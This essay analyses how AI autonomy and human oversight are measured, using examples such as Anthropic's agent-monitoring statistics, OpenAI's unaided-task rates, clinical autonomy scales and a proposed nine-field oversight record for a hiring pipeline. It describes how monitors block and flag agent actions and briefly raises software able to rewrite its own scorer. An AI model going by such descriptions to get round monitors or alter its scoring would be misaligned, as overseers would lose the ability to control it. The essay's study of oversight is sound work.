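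Over 90% of the work was at the level of AI collaboration or higher, but none reached AL5. So even the 26% has human supervisors by definition, and calling it "autonomous" would be wrong on Epoch's scale.

The raters were AI models from the company whose work they rated. They can apply a scale to hundreds of categories more cheaply than the nine people who rated the ZGCM-1 project, but they may share one another's mistakes. Their ratings also depend on what staff wrote down. If a researcher read an agent's results carefully and found nothing to change, there may be no message showing this, and the task could look more AI-led than it was. In the February study, Claude tended to make the opposite error, reporting human involvement where there was none. It is hard to say which kind of error affects the 26% more.

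The result also depends on how tasks are weighted. Suppose Claude leads 26 of 100 kinds of task, all of them quick. It would lead 26% of the categories but perhaps 5% of the working hours. The total can rise without any change in supervision if the company does more of the work that Claude already leads.

The oversight figures give a better idea of how often a person looks at what these agents do. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026. A monitoring system that checks actions before they happen blocked roughly one in 47,000 of them. A second system examines completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. The 50 with the highest priority, or one in 2,000, go to a person. These 50 checks come after the agent has acted, so they are closer to an audit than to human review. Staff may also see an agent's work in other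 ways, for example when they use its results.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined a related question, how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations to monitor measures such as the 26%.

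### Tasks completed unaided

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated the share of research tasks that the company's agents completed unaided, counting only tasks that researchers handed to agents and that would take a person two to four hours. The estimated share was 46% in October, up from 23% in March.

This is a success rate, so like a time horizon it measures capability more than autonomy. It also leaves out the tasks that researchers kept for themselves, perhaps because they expected the agents to fail.

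An overall success rate can hide large differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users. At those rates, a lab that gave agents nine monitoring tasks for every inference-coding task would report 74% success, while a lab with the opposite mix would report 30% with the same agents.

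People are involved before and after these tasks. An earlier OpenAI post with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The intern can be highly autonomous if the boundary encloses one task, but if it encloses the whole research programme, people make the decisions at both ends.

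Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* contains a clear example of the same ambiguity. In an experiment published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share of a performance gap that they closed. Two human researchers had closed 23% of it in about a week, and the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and someone has to check for that kind of problem outside the agents' scoring system.

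Both companies also publish figures on how much work AI does. According to the same essay, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that agents at OpenAI did 3.1 days of work for each day that a researcher worked. Agents would then account for about three quarters of all workdays, but an agent's workday might go into an experiment that a researcher throws away.

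| Figure | What it counts | What could raise it with no less supervision |
|---|---|---|
| 26% of research led by AI (Anthropic) | Work that AI mostly does while people supervise | Doing more of the work that AI already leads |
| 46% of tasks completed unaided (OpenAI) | Successes among tasks given to agents | Giving agents easier tasks |
| Over 80% of code (Anthropic) | Code that Claude wrote | Claude writing longer programs |
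| 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday (The Next Web) | Amount of agent work | Running more agents at once |

Authorship figures are also a poor measure of human review. Anthropic's engineers direct and review Claude's code, but an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes too. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. The reviewer is useful for quality control, but a change that only it had read would still have had no human review.

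### Separate fields for detection and decision

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small ones, to give reasons when they remove or restrict a user's content. Platforms send these statements to a public database run by the European Commission. The database records automation separately for two stages of moderation. One field records whether automated means detected the content, and another records whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated.

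If software finds a post and a moderator decides to remove it, detection is automated but the decision isn't. Only the decision is automated if a user reports a post and software removes it. A hiring database built the same way would show automated detection and a fully automated decision for each of the 800 rejections.

The database covers only restrictions. Software that examines a post and leaves it up creates no entry, so the records can't show how much of a platform's overall moderation is automated. A similar database for the hiring example would contain 995 rejections, about 80% of them fully automated, and nothing about the five people hired. Rejections are arguably the right denominator for anyone worried about wrongful rejections, but counting only them would miss weak applicants whom the software had advanced.

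Platforms could also apply the label "partially automated" differently. If software recommends removing a post and a moderator clicks to confirm, one platform could report the decision as partially automated because the software proposed it, and another could report it as not automated because a person made it. If a moderator removes an image and software then deletes 10,000 copies, a platform could report those deletions as fully automated, or as partially automated because they carry out a human judgement. Platforms fill in the fields themselves, so a difference between two platforms' shares of automated decisions may come from how they report rather than how they moderate.

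### Six semi-autonomous trials or 184

How records are labelled can change a count even when the definition stays the same. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (Rokach, 2026) used Claude to classify 8,532 AI-related clinical trials from the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov. Registry entries describe what researchers plan to test, so they are weaker evidence about autonomy than logs of what a system did.

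One of Rokach's scales ranks autonomy. At Level 1, the AI runs silently and has no effect on care. At Level 2, it advises a clinician, and at Level 3, it is part of the workflow, for example by placing orders automatically. At Level 4, "semi-autonomous", it directly adjusts a treatment, such as the rate of an infusion, and nobody has to authorise each change. Another scale ranks how close a system is to routine use. Its top stage is also called semi-autonomous and has the same definition as Level 4, so both scales should give the same number of semi-autonomous trials. But 184 trials (2.2% of the total) were semi-autonomous on the autonomy scale, and six (0.07%) were on the other.

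Rokach attributes the difference to inconsistent free-text labels in the source data and considers 184 more reliable. The details support this. About 125 of the 184 trials tested systems that measure a diabetic patient's blood glucose and adjust insulin automatically, which clearly fits the definition. On the other scale, only three systems in all of endocrinology, the specialty that treats diabetes, counted as semi-autonomous.

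Even 184 is a rough figure, since the paper's approximate totals for each type of Level 4 system add up to only 165. Level 4 also leaves out some AI that acts without review. Rokach's Level 2 is supposed to leave clinicians in charge, but in one of its subcategories the AI's output triggers a clinical action with no mandatory human check. Level 3 can include automatic orders that no clinician has to approve. A count of trials in which an AI can act on a patient before anyone reviews its output would have to include systems from all three levels.

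### Where developers draw the line

A study of software developers shows how coding rules affect a result when people describe autonomy in their own words. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked 448 developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role in their work over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. The team split the answers by task, which gave 1,535 responses, and placed each on a five-level scale:

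- *L1*: AI has no part in the task.
- *L2*: AI makes suggestions, and the developer does the work.
- *L3*: AI can do the work, but it takes effect only after the developer approves it.
- *L4*: AI decides and acts unless the developer vetoes it.
- *L5*: AI decides and acts with little or no human involvement.

Three language models from different companies labeled each response using a fixed set of rules. They checked for signs of each level in turn, starting with a refusal to use AI at all, and stopped at the first match. A label counted if at least two models agreed on it. Two researchers then independently coded the answers of 67 participants and agreed closely with the models (Cohen's kappas of 0.95 and 0.92).

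Developers chose L3 or below in 74% of responses, so most wanted to keep the final approval. Another 10% of responses were at L4 and 16% at L5. Developers were most cautious about design, planning and work with other people, such as mentoring. They gave AI less autonomy in tasks they identified with, and those who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work. One developer said of code review that "marking my approval puts my name on it".

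The order of the rules favours lower levels. Suppose a developer writes that AI can deploy software by itself, except that changes to the payment system need approval. The whole response could be classified as L3, because the test for an approval requirement comes before the test for independent action. This order suits the study's purpose of finding the most autonomy a developer would tolerate for the task as a whole, but it would poorly describe the deployments that developers would let AI do without approval.

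If a developer wrote that AI should run the security scans but mentioned neither approval nor a veto, another rule gave the response a label between L3 and L4. About 8% of responses fell between two levels, and Choudhuri and colleagues rounded each down to the lower level when calculating the distribution. If all of these had been between L3 and L4, the share that clearly stayed at L3 or below would have been about 66%. The high agreement between coders shows that they read such answers in the same way, but it doesn't settle how to count them. The team's statistical models kept the in-between labels, so its findings about which developers accept more autonomy don't depend on the rounding.

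The survey and Claude Code's logs can appear to conflict when they don't, because the survey recorded preferences and the logs record behaviour. A developer might let Claude Code make every edit without asking, then read the finished change before adding it to the product. That session would count towards the 40% with full auto-approval in Anthropic's figures, and the developer would also be among the 74% in the Microsoft survey who want to approve AI's work before it takes effect.

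## What a more precise taxonomy would have to record

The simplest way to stop a label from misleading people is to record the facts it leaves out. For the hiring company, those include which decision the label describes, how many applicants a person considered, and whether that person could still change the result. Judging by how existing labels fail, a taxonomy should record nine such facts.

### Nine criteria

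Each record should describe one act in one deployment. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the same hiring software was at Level 3 for deciding whom to hire and Level 8 for deciding whether to reject a particular applicant. Rating only the model or the product isn't enough either. Anthropic treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment and says it depends on the model's behaviour, the user's approach to oversight and the product's design.

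The record should state the *boundary and final output*. The company reviewed 100% of hires but only 20% of applicants, and these figures seem contradictory unless the record states the output for each.

Each stage needs its own rating. The hiring pipeline came out anywhere from Level 1 to Level 5, depending on the rule used to combine its stages. Readers can apply any of those rules to separate ratings, but they can't recover the separate ratings from an average.

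The taxonomy should record *coverage* for every class of output, including the cases that software filtered out. The recruiter's records include only the 200 applications she received, so the other 800 need a separate entry.

The record should include the *timing* of a review relative to when the output takes effect, because a manager who reads rejection emails a month after they were sent can't stop them.

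The taxonomy should also record whether the reviewer is a person or an AI, and what the reviewer can see and change. Cigna's doctors had the authority to refuse a denial but did not open the patients' files. If a chatbot approves each step of a medical agent's work, the agent's reviewer is not human.

Officials in Utah have drafted a legal definition that combines coverage, timing and the reviewer. As Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains, the draft on clinical AI, posted on 24 November, counts a review as meaningful only if a licensed provider has assessed each patient's output individually, before the patient receives it. The provider must also have the authority to change or reject it. Five practices do not count:

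- checking a sample of the outputs
- checking an output once the patient already has it
- confirming merely that the software ran or that somebody filled in a form
- letting an output go ahead unless the clinician stops it
- giving the clinician too many outputs, too little time or too little information to judge each one.

The ban on letting outputs go ahead by default is strict, because it excludes everything the OECD would call human-on-the-loop.

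Reviews that meet this definition can still differ in timing. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) distinguishes workflows where the clinician examines the case before seeing the AI's output from those where the output is available from the start. This difference can affect how outsiders judge the review. In an experiment that Nonalgorithmic describes, about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who had read a scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. A record of timing should therefore include whether the reviewer formed a view before seeing the AI's output.

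*Reversibility* covers more than whether someone can undo an act. In *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, Liu and Liu (2026) ask whether people can detect a possible failure, interrupt it, and reverse it or compensate for it clinically, and whether its consequences are limited. They were writing about robots that move patients, but the same questions apply to an email rejecting a job applicant. A wrongful rejection is hard to detect, impossible to interrupt once the email is sent, and reversible only until the company fills the post.

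A more precise taxonomy would have to record the consequences of a system's actions separately, because they can't be inferred from its level of autonomy. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* gives the example of two tools at the same level, one of which writes internal administrative summaries while the other explains consent to people joining a trial.

The record should include a system's *power to change the pipeline*, because software that can rewrite its own scorer may soon make the other entries outdated.

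The last item is the *date and source of the evidence*. Ratings under SAE's J3016 and INSYTE reflect how designers intend people to use a system, which may differ from how people actually use it. Lassiter and Bent add that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Each entry should therefore record whether the evidence comes from a design document, the code, a test or a log, and who supplied it.

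Outsiders often can't get this evidence. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to use public sources to fill in 45 fields for each of 30 widely used agents, including autonomy level, approval requirements and emergency stops. They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

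### How existing frameworks compare

One recent scheme was designed as a record from the start. Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, proposes that companies keep a table of the authority they have given to AI agents in cybersecurity, with one row per workflow. Each row contains five decisions:

- how independently the agent may perform each kind of action, such as reading, sending or deleting
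- which person answers for the agent's actions
- the point at which a person approves, overrides or rolls back an action
- the harm that remains possible, and the safeguard that limits it
- what would reopen the decision, and when the row expires.

For example, an agent that removes phishing emails can safely read every mailbox, but one wrong deletion could destroy a legitimate message. Reading and deleting therefore get separate levels in the same row. Zeltser notes that the same columns would work for an agent that screens résumés.

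The table below compares this scheme with five others. "Partly" means a framework covers the criterion incompletely or only in some cases. Several of these ratings are debatable.

| Criterion | SAE's J3016 | User roles (L1–L5) | INSYTE | Liu and Liu (A0–A4) | Zeltser | Utah draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One act in one deployment | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Boundary and final output | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
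| Each stage | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Coverage of every class | No | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Timing | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Reversibility | No | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Power to change the pipeline | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Date and source of evidence | No | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |

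J3016 does well on the boundary criterion because the task is always driving, so nobody has to choose it. The user roles do well on the evidence criterion because Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose certificates to go with them. INSYTE does poorly on the nine criteria because it rates whole systems, but it records much that they leave out, such as how varied a system's surroundings are.

The most serious gap is coverage, meaning how many cases software handles without human review. Liu and Liu's A2 level and Utah's definition both require a person to check every case, but neither framework records this number when software acts alone. A company using Zeltser's matrix could write that its résumé agent may send rejections by itself, and a reader still wouldn't know how many people it had rejected.

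Adding dimensions doesn't necessarily close such gaps. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends reporting four linked dimensions for medical robots, so that a single label doesn't hide important differences. Two describe capability, namely what the robot can do and what the AI can recommend. The other two describe how far the workflow runs without continuous input and who has authority over it. But a hospital could report all four without counting the patients whose results nobody checked.

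### A complete record

The following record covers one act, rejecting an applicant. The dates and version number are fictional.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Act and deployment | Rejecting an applicant, in one company's recruitment for five posts, October 2026, using version 4.2 of its screening software |
| Boundary | From the arrival of an application to the applicant's final result |
| Final output | Each of the 995 rejections |
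| Stages | Parsing, scoring and sorting: human out of the loop. Summarising: human support. Shortlisting and interviewing: people decide |
| Coverage | Rejected by software: 0 of 800. By the recruiter: 180 of 180. By the interviewers: 15 of 15 |
| Timing | For the 800, no check before the email leaves. For the other 195, a person decides before any rejection goes out |
| Reviewer | For the 800, nobody. For the 180, a human recruiter who sees the summary and the original application and can disregard the score. For the 15, human interviewers who meet the applicant and decide |
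| Reversibility | Nobody can interrupt an email. The company can reopen a rejection until it fills the posts, but reopened none |
| Power to change the pipeline | Only people can change the cut-off or the code |
| Evidence | The company's email log and decision records, 31 October 2026. No outside check |

Job offers would need a separate record, with coverage of five out of five.

Few people will read ten rows, so the company also needs a short label. It could derive one in three steps:

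1. Count every output of the act named in the record. For rejections, this includes applicants who never got an answer.
2. Count an output as human-reviewed only if a person examined it before it took effect, had the information needed to spot a mistake, and could change it.
3. Report the share of outputs that fail this test, next to the name of the act.

People considered 195 of the 995 rejections, so the label is "Rejections: 80% automatic". The company could call its rejections "human-reviewed" without qualification only if the automatic share were zero.

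This label is harder to improve without changing how the company treats applicants. If the recruiter clicked "reject all" after seeing only names and scores, the label would stay at 80%, because she would lack the information to spot a mistake. It would also stay at 80% if an engineer split the parser into three stages or added a language model before the recruiter's screen. If the software rejected 950 people instead of 800, the label would rise to 95%. The label doesn't measure how many mistakes the recruiter catches, so the company would have to measure that separately.

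### Do raters agree?

A taxonomy is reliable if different people who apply it to the same system get the same answer. To test this, researchers can give two raters the same documents on a set of systems and have them classify each system separately. The share of systems on which they agree exaggerates reliability, because raters would sometimes agree even if they were guessing.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

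$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, which depends on how often each rater uses each label (*Trace2Eval*, 2026).

Suppose two raters label 100 systems as "automatic" or "human-reviewed", and each rater applies each label to 50 systems. By chance, they would be expected to agree on "automatic" for 25% of systems and on "human-reviewed" for another 25%, so $p_e$ is 0.5. If they agree on 80 systems, kappa is $(0.8 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5)$, or 0.6, which means they achieved 60% of the possible improvement over chance.

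The same 80% agreement can be much less impressive. Suppose each rater calls 90 systems human-reviewed and ten automatic. Agreement expected by chance is then $0.9^2 + 0.1^2$, or 0.82, and kappa is about −0.11, slightly worse than chance. All 80 agreements are about human-reviewed systems, and the raters never agree that a system is automatic.

Some researchers blame low values of this kind on the statistic. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) reports that an AI classifier matched expert labels in 87% of cases, but kappa was only 0.618. It attributes the gap to uneven category sizes and prefers another measure, Gwet's AC1. That may be fair when the rare category is unimportant, but in an autonomy taxonomy the rare category could be the systems that act without review, so failing to agree on them would be a serious fault. Kappa is also undefined if both raters put everything in one category,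 because the formula then divides by zero. This happened with one group of tasks in *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026).

On an ordered scale, confusing Level 1 with Level 5 is worse than confusing Level 4 with Level 5. Weighted kappa therefore penalises larger disagreements more heavily, and the choice of weights can change the result considerably. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters scored seven AI governance mechanisms on a four-point scale. They agreed exactly on five and differed by one point on two. Kappa was 0.53 without weights, 0.63 with a penalty proportional to the distance, and 0.74 with a penalty proportional to its square. If the raters had agreed on one more mechanism, the last figure would have been 0.87. So researchers should choose the weights in advance, as the paper did, and rate far more than seven systems.

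Few such figures exist for autonomy scales published since 2025:

| Work | What raters classified | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Cihon and colleagues | Ten AI agent applications, from their code | Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 overall, 0.65 for human in the loop and 0.30 for actions |
| Choudhuri and colleagues | Developers' survey answers about the autonomy they would accept | Weighted kappa of 0.94 between two researchers |
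| Staufer and colleagues | 45 facts about each of 30 agents, including autonomy level | Discrepancies in 37 of 1,350 fields; no kappa |

Of these, only Cihon and colleagues' figures show how far raters agree beyond chance about real systems, and they come from a small sample of ten applications. Choudhuri and colleagues' much higher figure shows that two people can apply a detailed set of rules to short texts consistently, but not that they would agree about a pipeline. In the AI Agent Index, a second annotator reviewed each entry, which is an easier test than filling in the field from scratch. Other scales, such as the clinical levels of Liu and Liu and those in *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, have not yet been tested for rater agreement.

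Anyone testing the nine criteria should report agreement separately for each field, since some facts are harder to establish than others. When Allmendinger and colleagues had two AI models code incidents independently, kappa was 0.86 to 0.92 for which company provided the system but only 0.66 to 0.84 for which deployed it.

The test should also require raters to draw the boundary. If researchers tell every rater that the final output is the rejection email, agreement will probably be high, but the test will omit the step most likely to cause disagreement. A better design would have one group of raters choose the boundary and give another group a fixed one. The difference between the two groups' kappas would show how much of the disagreement comes from choosing the boundary.

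### Certificates and expiry dates

A record that others can check could support an *autonomy certificate*, which Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* as a way to cap an agent's level of autonomy. To get one, a developer gives an outside body a working copy of the agent and an *autonomy case*, with evidence that the agent will stay within the cap. The body runs its own private tests, then either issues the certificate or asks for a revised agent or case. The certificate stays with the agent's metadata so that other developers and agents can read it before working with the agent.

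The certificate applies only to a particular model, set of prompts and tools, and setting. Adding a tool that can alter a database might create new situations in which the agent should ask for approval, and moving the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard might create new ways to divide the work. The developer has to renew the certificate after either change, although the certifier could review a minor update faster.

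Zeltser gives each row an expiry date that applies even if nothing changes. An agent can gain autonomy as its track record improves and lose it after mistakes, such as removing two legitimate messages in a quarter. A significant change to its model also reopens the decision, because the agent earned its autonomy with the previous model.

The two approaches complement each other. A certificate gives outsiders some assurance about an agent, but the certifier doesn't see how each customer uses it. A row in Zeltser's matrix describes one company's use, but the company writes the row itself, possibly with nobody to check it. For example, a hiring company could buy an agent certified up to L4, where the user approves consequential actions, then record that its recruiter approves each rejection after seeing only the score. The certificate would be valid even though every rejection would still be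 automatic by the three-step rule.

### Would a simple threshold be enough?

Lawmakers have to specify which systems a law covers, and buyers have to choose between products. Both tasks are hard with ten rows of entries for each act. Simplicity also has scientific value. Choudhuri and colleagues chose a single scale over separate ratings for each function because one level per task let them compare very different kinds of software work.

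Thresholds have drawbacks, however. Porter and colleagues note that the car industry uses terms such as "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" to get around regulatory uncertainty about Level 3. In medicine, *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* argues that a simple human-in-the-loop requirement is inadequate, because existing frameworks don't define how oversight should increase with autonomy or what level of review remains meaningful. It proposes clearer thresholds, rules for escalation, and minimum conditions for human control.

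A fuller record still allows a simple rule, because a regulator can compute a threshold from it. A law could cover any act that software performs on someone without a qualifying review, and the coverage, timing and reviewer fields would show whether it covers the hiring company's rejections. Another regulator could use the same record to set the limit at 5% of outputs. Nobody can work backward from the word "autonomous" to learn how many applicants a recruiter considered.

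Utah's draft combines the two. According to Nonalgorithmic, the draft sorts clinical AI into three classes. *Assistive* systems take no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. *Directive* systems act before a provider reviews the action, under an approved written protocol. *Integrated autonomous* systems diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review. Directive and integrated autonomous systems could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, so the legal threshold is whether the system acts before meaningful review.

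The same draft would require hospitals to keep a written record of six things about every AI tool: which version is running, which class it belongs to, which patients it is used on, who may act on its output and when a clinician must review or overrule it, who is told about failures, and who is legally responsible. The draft is only a proposal, put out for comment, but it shows that lawmakers can require a record and still keep a simple rule.

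A computed threshold is only as reliable as the entries used to compute it. The company could claim that its recruiter had enough information to judge each rejection, and a court might have to decide whether the recruiter did. Keeping records also takes work. Zeltser limits the matrix to workflows where an agent's mistakes would be damaging or hard to reverse, and suggests starting with two or three rows. Even that would be more than many organisations have. Zeltser cites a 2026 survey in which 41% of organisations said they used generative AI for security tasks under a strict policy, while another 39% used it informally with no policy.

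A separate objection, from Anthropic, is that it is too early for laws to prescribe how people must review AI, because requiring approval for every action could slow people down without making anyone safer. Utah's draft does prescribe a form of review for assistive systems, since a clinician's chance to veto an output doesn't count. A duty to keep records would be less restrictive, because a company could approve each action, monitor the agent or audit it afterwards, as long as it recorded which it did and for how many outputs.

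Most of Anthropic's evidence comes from software, where programmers can test and compare code before they release it. Anthropic accepts that people may move from approval to monitoring more slowly in fields where checking an output takes as much expertise as producing it.
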